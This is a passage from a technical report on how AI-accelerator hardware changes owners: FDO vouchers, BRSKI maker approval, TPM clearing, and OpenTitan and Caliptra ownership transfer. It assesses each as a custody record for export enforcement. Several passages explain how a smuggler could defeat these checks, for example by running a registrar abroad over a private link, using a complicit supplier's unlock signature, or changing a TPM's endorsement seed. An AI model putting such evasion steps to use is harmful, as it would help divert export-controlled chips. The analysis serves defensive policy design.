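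Bussa and colleagues suggest that a rendezvous server should refuse a shorter voucher if it has already accepted a longer one. This would not help if B registered first.

They analysed versions 1.0 and 1.1, limited the model to vouchers with three entries, and did not try the attack on a real device. The weakness probably remains in version 2.0, because a device's stored credentials still don't include a count of sales and a rendezvous server still replaces an owner's earlier address with a later one. A buyer could reduce the risk by onboarding new hardware on a closed network with its own rendezvous server, where B can't reach it.

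*Security Analysis of FIDO Device Onboarding Protocol*, a master's thesis at Paderborn University, compared Intel's reference implementation with DEVITY's product KEYNOA and reported implementation-level security gaps. These are easier to fix than a flaw in the protocol, because a software update can close them.

### Adoption

Several groups have built software for FDO, including Intel and DEVITY. The *FIDO device onboarding glossary* from Fedora, a Linux distribution, explains how to use FDO. The open-source library *go fdo* supports resale. A seller enters a voucher's GUID and a file containing the next owner's public key, and the program adds the entry to the voucher.

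None of this shows how many devices ship with vouchers or how often people use them to resell devices. Resale has probably been tested less than installation, since a company can use FDO for years to install new equipment without selling any of it. A server could run the FDO software, but its voucher would not cover a GPU that someone removed and sold separately.

### The voucher as a custody record

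A voucher is good evidence that the holder of one key approved a transfer to another key. A custody record also has to show who the holders were, but vouchers normally identify them only by public key. The FIDO Alliance expects makers and owners to change keys over time to obscure their identities, because an attacker with many vouchers could otherwise work out which devices went to which companies. Two vouchers from the same distributor might therefore show different keys.

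If Lenovo had supplied vouchers with the GPUs that Hsu ordered, it would have signed the vouchers over to whatever key Hsu provided, and the signatures would have been valid. Investigators who later found the matching private key on Hsu's computer could have used it to prove that he held the hardware. That evidence would be useful in court but would do little to stop a shipment.

Someone can also control a device without legally owning it. The FIDO Alliance states that FDO's "owner" may not be the device's legal owner. Engineers discussed the same problem in a thread titled *maintain ownership* on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. One participant proposed defining ownership as logical control, meaning the right to set and replace the key that a device uses to check firmware updates. Another objected that this definition leaves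 no obvious way to define theft, because a thief who gains control would count as the owner. A custody record that used this definition would list the thief as the next holder and show nothing unusual.

Devices can also change hands without a new entry:

- A seller can give the buyer its private key. The voucher then still ends with the same key, though somebody else now uses it.
- After onboarding, a seller can hand over the running machine with its administrator passwords. FDO is dormant by then and plays no part in the sale.
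- Under delegation, a new feature in version 2.0, a company's head office can authorise many sites to onboard devices in its name. Hardware can then move from one site to another while the voucher stays the same.

Large companies often buy machines centrally and decide later where each should go. Delegation lets them do this without copying the head office's private key to every site, which would be dangerous. For export controls, though, moving a server from a company's Singapore site to its Shenzhen site may matter more than selling it to a neighbour in Singapore.

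The FIDO Alliance intends each voucher only to connect a device with its first user. It leaves other uses outside the standard and doesn't claim that vouchers are a custody record.

### Joining the vouchers together

The strongest reply to these objections is that the missing history can be recovered. The device keeps its attestation key through every onboarding, and each voucher contains the device's certificate chain. If every seller sent a copy of its voucher to a registry indexed by device certificate, the registry could link the A-to-C and C-to-D vouchers to the same server. It could also match each public key to a verified company and decide what to disclose to other buyers.

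Vouchers could carry some of this information themselves. Each entry has an optional field for supply-chain data, and a holder can use a certificate in place of a bare key. The FIDO Alliance recommends against both unless the user can justify them, and its certification staff review the privacy effects. Complying with export law might well count as a justification, but the optional field is not encrypted, so everyone further down the chain could read it.

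A registry would undo much of the privacy that the FIDO Alliance designed into FDO. The GUID changes at every onboarding so that outsiders can't follow a device from one owner to the next. The attestation key is the known exception, and the Alliance offers two ways to avoid being tracked through it, which are to use FDO only once in a device's life or to use it where an attacker would learn nothing, such as on a closed network. A registry would index devices by that key and list which companies have which hardware, information valuable to thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services.

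That is a lot to give up to know who owned a small sensor in someone's home. The case for a registry is much stronger for an H100 that costs tens of thousands of dollars and needs an export licence, and the registry would affect the privacy of far fewer owners. It would still depend on sellers reporting each transfer, so it would miss a sale by a smuggler who didn't send in the last voucher.

### Vouchers that only the maker can issue

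FDO lets each holder approve the next. *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, by Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, gives that decision to the maker. The IETF published it as RFC 8995, mainly for routers and other network equipment. An FDO voucher is a chain that grows with each sale, whereas a BRSKI voucher is a single signed statement from the maker's online service that names the network a particular device should join. BRSKI's voucher format comes from an earlier standard, RFC 8366.

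When C plugs in a new router, the process runs as follows:

1. The router finds C's registrar, a server that decides which devices may join C's network, and presents its factory identity (IDevID).
2. The registrar checks this identity and asks the maker's signing service for a voucher.
3. If the service agrees, it signs a voucher that names C's registrar and adds an entry to its log for that router.
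4. The router checks the voucher with a key that the maker installed at the factory. It then accepts C's registrar, which can give it an LDevID.

If C sells the router to D, D resets it to factory condition and repeats the process, so the maker has to approve the transfer. Pritikin and colleagues leave open the possibility of later versions letting owners transfer devices without the maker, but the current version does not.

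Unlike FDO, BRSKI has a maker's log that keeps a history of each device through every resale. The log lists previous owners in anonymised form, and D's registrar can examine it before accepting the router. The signing service alone doesn't track who legally owns a device. A maker can add an ownership tracker, which uses sales records to link each device to its buyer, but this works only if distributors report their sales accurately. In the Hsu case, the tracker would also have recorded the false customer.

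### Used, stolen and grey-market equipment

A maker that can refuse a voucher can also block a resale. The IETF standard has separate sections on used or stolen equipment and on grey-market equipment. If an owner reports a theft, the maker can refuse the next voucher request, and a thief who tries to enrol the device through the normal process reveals an identity and a location. For an ordinary resale, the seller can notify the maker, or the maker can allow transfers by default. But a maker could also refuse because it disapproves of the sale, has stopped supporting the product or wants a support fee. Even an honest maker needs a way to handle false theft reports, since a spiteful seller could use one to disable a device after taking the buyer's money.

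Grey-market equipment is genuine equipment that someone moves out of the market where the maker sold it. Pritikin and colleagues give export regulation as one reason makers sell different products in different countries. They note that a maker could refuse to issue a voucher because of the registrar's apparent location, what the maker knows about the customer, or even satellite coordinates from the device. This comes close to a control on diversion, and it would be automatic in BRSKI, but it could also block legitimate buyers. A global company might buy a router in one country and manage it from a registrar in another, which would look the same to the maker as a grey-market sale.

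For accelerators, this would make laundering through resale harder than it is under FDO. If a registrar in Shenzhen sent a request for a server that the maker had sold in Virginia, the maker could refuse and alert the authorities. A smuggler could get around this by running the registrar somewhere acceptable and connecting the server to it over a private link, because the maker's service communicates with the registrar and not directly with the device. The maker also decides only at enrolment, so a server that has joined a network can move to another country and keep working until somebody resets it.

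Central approval also gives attackers a single target. Someone who stole the maker's signing key could issue vouchers for other people's devices, although each device would also have to go through a factory reset. Pritikin and colleagues point out that an intruder might use a long paperclip to reach the reset button through the ventilation holes of a locked cage. After such a theft, the maker would have to send new firmware to every affected device, and devices in warehouses would remain vulnerable until someone unpacked and updated them. Someone who broke into the online service could also steal its list of customers and devices, a risk that a voucher registry would also create.

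Owners need the service to keep running for as long as they want to resell their equipment, which may be longer than the maker stays in business. Richardson and Werner's advice on running such a service, *Operational Considerations for Voucher infrastructure for BRSKI MASA*, was still a draft when they last updated it in August 2026. NVIDIA cannot legally support restricted chips in China, so under a system like BRSKI it would have a reason to refuse every request there. Lawful second-hand buyers elsewhere would also depend on NVIDIA, which already refuses to transfer support entitlements.

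## Trusted platform modules: what clearing removes and what survives

A seller can prepare a computer's trusted platform module (TPM) for a new owner with a single command, TPM2_Clear. It erases the seller's keys, data and passwords but preserves the endorsement key, which identifies the individual TPM. The command works offline and without the maker's approval, whereas FDO and BRSKI both need a server on the network before a device can be transferred.

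In the generation before TPM 2.0, the current standard, clearing wiped everything except the endorsement key, according to Debian's *TCG Software Stack Developer's Reference*. TPM 2.0 achieves the same result by computing the owner's keys and the endorsement key from different secret numbers.

### Hierarchies, seeds and templates

TPM 2.0 sorts keys into groups called hierarchies. Each of the three that matter for resale has its own seed, a long random number that stays inside the TPM:

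- The platform hierarchy is for the computer's maker, whose startup firmware controls it.
- The storage hierarchy is for the owner. It protects secrets such as disk-encryption keys.
- The endorsement hierarchy contains the endorsement key, which the TPM's maker normally certifies.

A TPM has little memory, so it doesn't need to store the key at the top of a hierarchy, called a primary key. It can compute the key again whenever software supplies the right template, which is a public description of the key's algorithm, size and permitted uses:

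primary key = derivation function (seed, template, optional secret data)

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) requires that the same inputs always produce the same key. Changing even one bit of the template produces an unrelated key. If the TPM replaces the seed, the old template also produces an unrelated key, and nobody can recover the previous key.

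John S (2020) reports in *Relating tpm2_createprimary, Primary Seeds, and tpm2_clear* that he created a primary key twice and got the same key both times, but got a different one when he repeated the command after clearing the TPM. He had thought the seeds were permanent. William Roberts, an Intel engineer, explained on the same mailing list that clearing replaces only the storage seed. If John S had created an endorsement key instead, the same template would have produced the same key before and after clearing.

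One endorsement seed can produce several endorsement keys, because each template gives a different one. A TPM may have one key for RSA and another for elliptic-curve cryptography. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced version 185 of the TPM specification, which adds endorsement keys that use ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. A registry would therefore need to record which endorsement keys belong to the same TPM, or one server could appear in it as two machines.

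### Who can clear a TPM

TPM2_Clear requires either platform authorisation or lockout authorisation. The lockout password is mainly for unlocking a TPM that has stopped accepting passwords after too many wrong guesses. It is empty by default, so until an owner sets one, anybody with administrator access to the operating system can clear the TPM. Arch Linux's *tpm2_clear(1)* describes a command-line tool that uses lockout authorisation by default.

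Users don't normally know the platform password, because the firmware sets it again each time the computer starts. However, most firmware menus have an option to clear the TPM that uses platform authorisation on the user's behalf. A buyer can therefore clear a server's TPM if the seller forgot to do so or lost the lockout password. A thief who gets into the firmware menu can do the same, because TPM2_Clear doesn't check who legally owns the machine.

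An owner can use the lockout password to disable clearing, for example to stop malicious software from destroying the server's keys. Only platform authorisation can enable it again. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_clearcontrol(1)* says that the platform can always clear the TPM, but under the 2025 specification the firmware must first re-enable the clear command. This makes little difference to a resale, since the firmware has authority both to re-enable the command and to clear the TPM.

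### TPM2_Clear step by step

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 3* (2014) includes reference code for the command. The 2025 specification lists nearly the same effects, which occur in this order in the code:

1. The TPM checks that it can write to its permanent memory and that nobody has disabled clearing.
2. It replaces the storage seed with a new random number.
3. It replaces two further secrets, called proof values. The TPM uses them to recognise keys and other material that it previously encrypted and saved outside itself, so those saved copies stop working.
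4. It enables the storage and endorsement hierarchies in case the last owner disabled them.
5. It empties the owner, endorsement and lockout passwords, along with any policies, which are rules that software can satisfy in place of a password.
6. It removes every key in the storage and endorsement hierarchies from its memory and deletes the data that the owner stored there.
7. It restores the limits on password guessing to their defaults.
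8. It sets its clock and its counts of resets and restarts to zero.

Under the 2025 specification, clearing the TPM also increases a counter that tracks changes to its measurement registers. An application can use this counter to ensure that permission granted before the clear no longer works.

The TPM's identity survives step 6, even though that step deletes any stored copy of the endorsement key. Clearing doesn't change the endorsement seed, so the TPM can compute the same key again from the same template, and the maker's certificate still matches it.

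| Item | Result | Effect on a resale |
|---|---|---|
| Storage seed | Replaced | The seller's storage keys are gone for good |
| Keys held in the storage and endorsement hierarchies | Erased | Software must create or regenerate any key it needs |
| Data stored by the owner | Erased | The buyer cannot read it |
| Owner, endorsement and lockout passwords | Reset to empty | The seller cannot lock the buyer out |
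| Password-guessing limits | Reset to defaults | Failed guesses no longer count against the buyer |
| Clock and restart counts | Reset to zero | Evidence of earlier use disappears |
| Data stored under platform authority | Kept | The endorsement key's certificate survives if the maker stored it this way |
| Platform seed | Kept | The firmware's own keys still work |
| Endorsement seed | Kept | The endorsement key and its certificate still match |

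### The same server before and after a sale

Suppose company C runs a server and then sells it to company D. C's monitoring system checked the server using an attestation key, which a TPM uses to sign reports about the computer's state. C created this key, and its certificate authority certified it. An attestation key resembles an LDevID, the credential an owner adds, while the endorsement key is closer to the maker's IDevID.

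When C clears the TPM, the attestation key stops working. C's certificate for that key may remain valid for years, but no machine can produce a signature that matches it. If C's disks are still in the server and relied on the TPM to unlock them, they also become unreadable unless somebody has a separate recovery key.

The exception is an attestation key that C made as a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy, with a known template and no secret data. D can use the same template to recreate it, and D's server could then pass for C's. C can prevent this by revoking the certificate when it sells the server.

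After the sale, D's software regenerates the endorsement key and creates a new attestation key. D's certificate authority needs proof that both keys are in the same TPM. The obvious method would be for the endorsement key to sign the attestation key, but standard endorsement keys can only decrypt. The TPM therefore uses an exchange called credential activation:

1. D's server sends the authority the endorsement key's certificate and the public part of the new attestation key.
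2. The authority follows the certificate chain to the TPM maker's root. It also checks that the attestation key has the right attributes, including that it cannot leave the TPM.
3. The authority picks a random secret and a second random value. It encrypts the second value with the public endorsement key. From that value and the attestation key's name, which is a hash of its public description, it derives a key and encrypts the secret with it. It also adds a keyed hash that covers the name.
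4. The server passes the result to its TPM, which uses the endorsement key to recover the second value. The TPM then checks the keyed hash against the name of the attestation key it has loaded, and releases the secret only if they match.
5. The server returns the secret to the authority, which certifies the attestation key.

A computer with a different TPM would fail to decrypt the challenge in step 4, because it doesn't have the private endorsement key. If the right TPM tried to use another attestation key, the name would not match. An authority can also encrypt the finished certificate and skip the final reply, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) describes the challenge and response used here as the more likely choice.

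D's authority now has a record that links its new attestation key to the old endorsement key. C's authority may have a similar record from when it first set up the server. Together, the two records would show that the same TPM had been at both companies. However, neither clearing nor credential activation combines the records or reveals to D's authority that C ever had the server.

### Changing the endorsement seed

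TPM 2.0 also defines a command, TPM2_ChangeEPS, that does change the identity by replacing the endorsement seed with a new random number. The command removes every key in the endorsement hierarchy and prevents saved keys from the old hierarchy from loading. It needs platform authorisation, so the startup firmware controls access to it. The Trusted Computing Group advises extreme caution because certificates for the old endorsement keys cannot validate the new ones.

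An owner might want to replace the TPM's endorsement seed for privacy before selling a machine, or because they suspect that the TPM's maker kept a copy of the original seed. A smuggler might want to replace it too, but the new key would have no maker's certificate. The smuggler would need someone to certify it, and an authority that requires a maker's certificate would refuse to enrol the TPM. A smuggler could more easily fool an owner who registers whatever endorsement key a machine presents on its first day, because a machine with a changed identity would look like a new one.

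It is unclear how many TPMs support this command. In the 2020 discussion, Roberts said he didn't think he had ever seen it in a production TPM. John S searched his Infineon TPM's command list for "eps" and found nothing, which he took as confirmation. But the list spells the name with capitals, so Roberts told him to repeat the search ignoring case. An Infineon employee said the company's TPMs with firmware versions 7.8x did support the command. It was apparently uncommon, but an operator can check whether a particular server supports it by listing the TPM's commands and searching the list, ignoring case.

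Firmware updates are another possible threat to the endorsement key. The change history in the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 document says that an update should preserve the endorsement keys installed by the TPM's maker. The next revision weakened the rule on preserving seeds and similar state from a requirement ("shall") to a recommendation ("should"). A maker could therefore release an update that changed a TPM's identity and still follow the specification. However, it would then have to issue new certificates to every affected customer, which gives it a strong reason to avoid such an update.

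### Separate TPM chips and firmware TPMs

Some TPMs are separate chips, either soldered to the main board or mounted on a small plug-in module. A firmware TPM is software that runs in a protected part of another chip, often the main processor. It typically derives its seeds from secrets built into that chip and keeps other data in flash memory on the board. Both kinds accept the same clear command, but they respond differently to repairs:

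| Part replaced | Soldered TPM chip | Plug-in TPM module | Firmware TPM in the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Endorsement key stays | Endorsement key stays | The new processor brings a different key |
| Main board | The new board brings a different key | The key stays if the technician moves the module | The key usually stays, but stored data may be lost |

Some firmware TPMs run in the chipset, the chip that connects the processor to other parts of the computer. If the chipset is on the main board, replacing the board changes the endorsement key, just as it does with a soldered TPM.

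A repair that changes the endorsement key affects the server much more than clearing the TPM does. The owner may need recovery keys to read the disks and has to enrol the server again. As with a replacement GPU die, nothing links the new key to the old one, so the owner or workshop has to record the repair separately.

An endorsement key that survives a repair may end up in a different machine. Someone could move a plug-in TPM from a lawfully held server to a diverted one, and the endorsement key's certificate would remain valid because it describes only the TPM. A firmware TPM is harder to move on its own, but processors are sold second-hand, and each one would bring its endorsement key to the next machine. A platform certificate can expose such changes by binding a list of the server's components to the endorsement key.

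Neither kind of TPM covers the GPUs in the server, which keep their own keys when C clears the TPM.

### No record of the sale

TPM2_Clear works well for an honest resale. The seller doesn't have to trust the buyer with old keys, the buyer doesn't inherit unknown passwords, and anyone who needs to recognise the TPM still can. A smuggler who clears a diverted server gets the same endorsement key back, so clearing alone cannot hide the TPM's identity.

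Even a complete list of TPM clears would be a poor record of sales. Clearing does not record a seller, a buyer or a date. A company may clear a TPM before reinstalling an operating system and then keep the server for another five years. Companies may also sell running servers without clearing anything.

The TPM doesn't keep such a list. The 2014 reference code has a counter called clearCount, but it counts a type of restart, and TPM2_Clear sets it to zero. Clearing also resets the clock, which measures how long the TPM has been running and appears in its signed reports. Just after a clear, a server that has run continuously for three years would show almost the same clock value as a new one.

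A server maker could add a more durable count using existing TPM features. Data that the firmware stores under platform authority survives TPM2_Clear, so the maker could create a counter under that authority and have the firmware increment it before each clear. The firmware would also have to disable clearing by default, so nobody could use the lockout password to bypass the count. D would then know how many times previous owners had cleared the server, but still wouldn't know who they were.

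The TPM can also link a key to a document. Software can supply outside information when it creates a primary key, and the Trusted Computing Group intends this to permanently and verifiably link the key to data about its owner. The TPM can later sign a statement that it created the key with this information. D could supply a hash of the sales contract when creating its first attestation key, then give the contract and the signed statement to a registry. The registry could confirm that D's TPM created the key with that contract's hash, but not that the contract was truthful.

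### Privacy between successive owners

The main objection to a permanent endorsement key is that it lets people link one owner to the next, as an FDO device's attestation key does. If someone sells a personal laptop, the key might connect the buyer's activity to the seller's. It might also reveal which competitor bought a cloud company's old servers.

The TPM's design limits how often anyone needs to see the endorsement key. That key cannot sign, so the TPM signs routine reports with attestation keys, and an owner can create a different one for each service. Their certificates don't have to name the endorsement key. An owner can also set a password on the endorsement hierarchy or disable it until the next restart, although any certificate stored elsewhere in the TPM may remain readable.

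The certificate authority therefore knows which attestation keys belong to which TPM, and a breach or court order could expose that information. To address this, TPM 2.0 also supports direct anonymous attestation, which lets a TPM prove that it belongs to a group of genuine TPMs without revealing which member it is. Even the authority cannot link the TPM's signatures to its endorsement key.

For export enforcement, by contrast, a regulator tracing a diverted accelerator wants to link its successive owners, which anonymous signatures would prevent. Ordinary attestation keys are better suited to this. An approved authority could record the links between keys and disclose them only to the regulator, while customers and competitors would see keys that appeared unrelated. This would protect commercial secrets reasonably well if the authority kept its database secure, but every owner would have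 to use an approved authority. TPM owners can run their own authorities, and if C and D both do, each can keep its half of the server's history private.

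## OpenTitan and Caliptra: changing the owner inside a root-of-trust chip

Clearing a TPM removes the seller's keys, but it doesn't determine whose firmware the machine will run next. Two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, control this inside the root of trust. The chip holds the owner's public key and checks the owner's signature on firmware before running it. When the device changes owners, the new owner's key has to replace the old one, normally without the maker's help in either design.

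OpenTitan is a design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance publishes, is a block that chip makers build into a larger chip. In both designs, the "owner" is whoever holds the signing keys. As in FDO, the term refers to control, not legal ownership.

The two projects' ownership-transfer documents are better evidence of how a transfer could work than of what any current accelerator can do. Neither project's documents name a server or accelerator that uses its mechanism, and OpenTitan marks its newer protocol as a draft. Caliptra's mechanism depends on the Caliptra Subsystem. CHIPS Alliance (2024) released the first Caliptra specification in March 2024 and added the Subsystem in July 2025, so a chip built to the first version would lack it.

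### Why data-centre operators wanted the maker out of the sale

A data-centre operator wants to be sure that its devices run only firmware it has approved. The simplest way is to burn a hash of the operator's public key into each device's fuses. This is secure, but it permanently ties the device to its first owner, much as some server processors become locked to one vendor's boards. The CHIPS Alliance, which promotes an alternative in its article *Device Ownership Transfer*, says that undoing the lock takes an expensive return to the manufacturer and that reusable hardware ends up in landfill.

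Each holder could instead sign the device over to the next, as with an FDO voucher. Hillier and Zhang rejected this in their transfer specification for the Open Compute Project (OCP), where data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs. They argue that it creates serious logistical problems for vendors and owners at the scale of the largest operators, especially when operators install or retire equipment. For example, an operator retiring 10,000 servers might sell them to a broker who has no buyers yet, so there would be no final owner's key to sign.

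Hillier and Zhang have the owner authorise only the release of the device. The device then returns to a default state in which it checks firmware against the vendor's keys alone, and the next owner can claim it. Whoever installs a key first becomes the owner, an approach known as trust on first use. Hillier and Zhang accept that this gives an attacker more opportunity to claim a device first, and they rely on attestation and a vendor reset to limit the damage.

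Neither the specification nor the article quantifies the costs of the older methods, but the practical argument is convincing. Two engineers at NVIDIA, a major accelerator maker, wrote the specification and were willing to leave the manufacturer out of ordinary resales, though this doesn't mean NVIDIA's GPUs support the scheme.

### OpenTitan's creator and owner identities

OpenTitan distinguishes the silicon creator, which makes the chip and gives it its first identity, from the silicon owner, which signs the firmware that runs on it. Each has a separate identity key on the chip. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* explains how the chip computes the secrets behind them. It uses a derivation function, as a TPM does. For attestation, the chain is:

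creator root key = derivation function (factory root key, hardware secret, hash of startup code, life-cycle and debug state, device identifier, hash of fuse contents)

intermediate key = derivation function (creator root key, creator seed, measurement of the creator's firmware)

owner key = derivation function (intermediate key, owner seed, measurement of the owner's settings and firmware)

A transfer replaces the owner seed and the owner's settings and firmware, so only the third key has to change. The creator identity stays the same because it comes from the first key. The owner identity comes from the third key, so D's will differ from C's.

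According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the maker certifies the creator identity at the factory, and the chip uses that identity to sign a certificate for each new owner identity. A checker can therefore trace D's certificate back to the maker.

Some firmware updates can invalidate the creator identity and its certificate, which breaks this chain. According to OpenTitan, a new owner then has to trust the certificate supplied by the current owner, unless there is a shared registry of devices. This would be a serious weakness in a second-hand market, where the buyer may need to check the seller more than anyone else.

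### Selling an OpenTitan chip

The newer draft from OpenTitan gives a chip five ownership states:

| State | What the chip accepts |
|---|---|
| LockedOwner | No new owner |
| UnlockedSelf | New settings from the current owner |
| UnlockedAny | Any new owner |
| UnlockedEndorsed | Only the new owner whose key the current owner approved |
| Recovery | No new owner; the chip has none and needs repair by the company that set up this version of the product |

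Suppose C sells a server with an OpenTitan chip to D, and C already knows D's public key:

1. C signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command contains the chip's device number, D's public key and a random number (a nonce) that the chip currently holds. After a restart, the chip enters UnlockedEndorsed.
2. C delivers the server.
3. D writes its own keys and settings into a spare page of the chip's memory and signs them with its owner key.
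4. D loads firmware into the unused half of the main storage and tries to start it. If that fails, D can correct the settings and try again.
5. D signs an activation command with its activation key. The chip makes D's settings permanent and returns to LockedOwner.

The maker doesn't sign anything. If C doesn't know the buyer yet, it can choose UnlockedAny, but then anyone who handles the server in transit can claim it. C should also erase its data before the sale. The draft says that activation erases the previous owner's firmware, but it marks the field that requests this as unimplemented.

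If C loses its unlock key, whether it can replace the key depends on a setting called the update mode. Two of the four modes let C do so by using its owner key to sign a newer configuration that contains a new unlock key, and the other two do not. An owner who has lost both keys cannot transfer the chip, though the chip should still run firmware that the owner has already signed.

The chip's creator cannot help that owner. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, an alternative specification, lets the creator approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but does not let it unlock a locked one. An owner can therefore unlock a chip and return it to the creator for resale, and the creator can later approve the buyer without contacting the previous owner again.

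If the seller won't cooperate, D is in much the same position as if the key had been lost. When C takes the money and refuses to unlock the server, D legally owns a machine that accepts only C's firmware, and has to go to court to fix that. The same lock makes a stolen server less useful to a thief, but it doesn't hinder a smuggler whose supplier is complicit, because the supplier will sign the unlock.

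Until D activates the new settings, C can cancel the sale with a signed abort command, provided C can still send commands to the chip. After that, C cannot reinstate itself by replaying an old command, because the chip changes its nonce after every successful command. C could become the owner again only if D unlocked the chip.

### Returning an OpenTitan chip to its maker

To investigate a faulty chip, the maker needs test and debugging functions that are off in normal use. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines a return-to-manufacturer state that turns them back on. Entering this state from normal production requires a token that is unique to the chip and controlled by the creator. Before the transition, the hardware erases everything the owner stored in flash memory.

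The creator also cannot use this state to impersonate the owner. The life-cycle state is an input to the creator root key, so entering this state changes every key in the chain, and the chip can no longer produce signatures that match its factory certificate. The chip can never go back into production, so the customer must receive a different chip with a different identity. A creator can also rule out such returns by shipping the chip in PROD_END, an alternative production state.

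Another state, SCRAP, disables everything except a port for reading the chip's state. This would make it much harder to falsely report a chip as scrapped. A recycler could move each chip to SCRAP and an inspector could confirm it, so the custody record would not depend on the recycler's word. But the command does not need the owner's consent, so someone with access to the chip could also use it for sabotage. If OpenTitan were a separate chip on an accelerator board, scrapping it would not necessarily stop someone from moving the GPU to another board.

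### What Caliptra fuses and what it can change

Each time the device powers on, its startup code writes a hash of the owner's public key to a register, and Caliptra uses that hash to check the owner's signature on firmware. Caliptra therefore doesn't have to store the owner's key in fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes two possible sources for the hash. If an owner has locked the device to its own key, the hash comes from an ownership record in flash memory. Otherwise the startup code uses a fallback hash from the fuses, if the device maker has programmed one.

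| Item | Where it is | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret root key for ownership records | Derived from the hardware | No |
| Hashes of the vendor's firmware keys | Fuses, in 16 slots | The vendor can revoke keys and move to another slot |
| Fallback hash of an owner's key | Fuse, optional | Not through ownership transfer |
| Count of ownership changes | Fuses | Upwards only |
| Hash of the vendor's recovery key | Fuse, optional | Not in the standard layout |
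| Current owner's keys | Flash memory or a temporary register | Yes |

The fallback hash could cause problems for a second-hand buyer. If a device has C's key in that fuse, the key takes effect again after C unlocks the device and turns it off. D would presumably need firmware signed by C just to start the device and install a new key. CHIPS Alliance makes this fuse optional for devices that use ownership transfer, and a maker that expects resales should leave it blank.

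Where the vendor signs its firmware, an owner's signature is required in addition to the vendor's. If an accelerator used this scheme, its maker could still decide which firmware was available to every later owner, including the holder of a diverted unit.

### Selling a Caliptra chip

CHIPS Alliance sets out the mechanism in technical documentation that is also called *Device Ownership Transfer*. The owner has two key pairs. One is for signing firmware, and the other, the lock key, is for locking and unlocking ownership. To lock the device, the chip puts both public keys into an ownership record and protects it with a keyed hash:

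record key = derivation function (chip's secret root key, number of burned fuses)

tag = HMAC (record key, owner's public keys and related data)

Every lock or unlock burns one fuse. An odd number of burned fuses means that an owner has locked the device, and an even number means that it is unlocked. The tag allows the record to stay in ordinary flash memory.

| Event | Burned fuses | Owner's key in force |
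|---|---|---|
| C installs its key on a new device | 0 | C's, until the power goes off |
| C locks the device | 1 | C's |
| C unlocks it and turns it off | 2 | None |
| D installs its key | 2 | D's, until the power goes off |
| D locks the device | 3 | D's |

To unlock the device, C requests a challenge from the chip and signs it with the lock key. The chip checks the signature, restarts, burns the next fuse and erases the record. When D receives the device, it has no owner, so D can install a firmware key without authorisation. D then signs the lock command with its own lock key, and the chip writes a new record and burns another fuse.

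The chip will reject any copy C kept of its old record, because the copy's tag depends on a fuse count of 1 and the chip derives a different record key at a count of 3. C can't lower the count, because nobody can restore a burned fuse. This protection depends on the fuses resisting physical attacks, which CHIPS Alliance assumes they do.

C cannot reserve the device for D, so a courier who installs and locks a key before D does becomes the owner. D would notice when it tried to install its own key, and would have to ask the vendor for help. Hillier and Zhang also describe an attacker who intercepts a device, loads malicious firmware and passes it on. D might discover this only through attestation.

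The OCP specification lets owners choose how difficult unlocking should be. The challenge can be a random number, a device identifier or a fixed value. With a fixed value, an operator could probably unlock a whole fleet with one signature, but so could anyone who stole that signature.

### Lost keys and the vendor's override

A damaged ownership record is easy to fix if C has a backup. If the backup's tag matches the current fuse count, the chip accepts it and C remains the owner. A backup doesn't help if C has lost the private lock key, because the record contains only public keys.

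For that case, the vendor can have its own recovery key. To use this override, the vendor signs a random 48-byte challenge from the chip, which then burns a fuse and returns to having no owner. In CHIPS Alliance's reference startup code, this works only when the ownership record is missing or damaged, so a repairer might have to erase an intact one first. If the maker never programmed the recovery key's hash, the override is permanently unavailable. Under the OCP specification, a vendor may let owners turn the override off when they lock a device, which protects them from the vendor but could leave no way to recover from a lost key.

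The override may also help D if C has gone bankrupt or refuses to unlock the device. D can ask the vendor to release it, and the vendor has to judge whether D is a legitimate buyer or a thief. OpenTitan doesn't give its maker this power, so honest buyers in D's position can't get this help.

For export enforcement, the override would give the maker a rare chance to examine a used accelerator before helping its holder. But the challenge doesn't identify the chip, so a maker that signed challenges remotely would also need an attestation from the same device. Otherwise, it could release a diverted unit without knowing which one it was.

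### What a custody record could use

In Caliptra, the count of burned fuses is permanent evidence that someone locked or unlocked the device. This count could help reveal entries missing from a registry. Suppose the registry recorded a count of 3 when D locked its server. If D unlocks the server and sells it to E, who locks it again, the count should be 5. A count of 7 would mean that someone had locked and unlocked it once more in between.

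An honest owner can cause the same difference by unlocking a device for maintenance and locking it again. A vendor override also burns a fuse. A dishonest owner can avoid burning any by never locking the device and supplying its key after every power-up. The device could then pass through several companies without the count changing.

The count also has a limit. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives the default as 256 fuses, enough for 128 cycles of locking and unlocking, and recommends at least 64 fuses, or 32 cycles. Either should be plenty for ordinary resales. Once the fuses run out, owners can only use temporary keys, and later transfers don't change the count.

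Outsiders may not be able to read the count. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* defines a status command that returns it, but the command works over an internal connection and only if the platform enables recovery services. The reply is unsigned, so a remote checker would have to trust the server's management controller to pass it on accurately. The OCP's general information command returns the current state and hashes of the owner's public keys, but not the count.

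Hillier and Zhang recommend that vendors add the ownership state and the owner's keys to signed attestation reports. A regulator could then see when those keys had changed and ask the device's last known holder to explain. The regulator would still need a list matching keys to companies, as with FDO vouchers. For a full history, vendors would also have to add the fuse count to the signed report.

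OpenTitan keeps less history that an outsider can use. Its *Ownership Transfer* specification includes a counter that rises with each new owner, and its designers were considering a hash linking each owner's entry to the previous one. That hash would resemble a custody chain inside the chip, but its purpose would be to help the chip check its own memory, using a secret that outsiders don't have. The newer draft's owner configuration has no such counter, and its version number tracks updates by a single owner.

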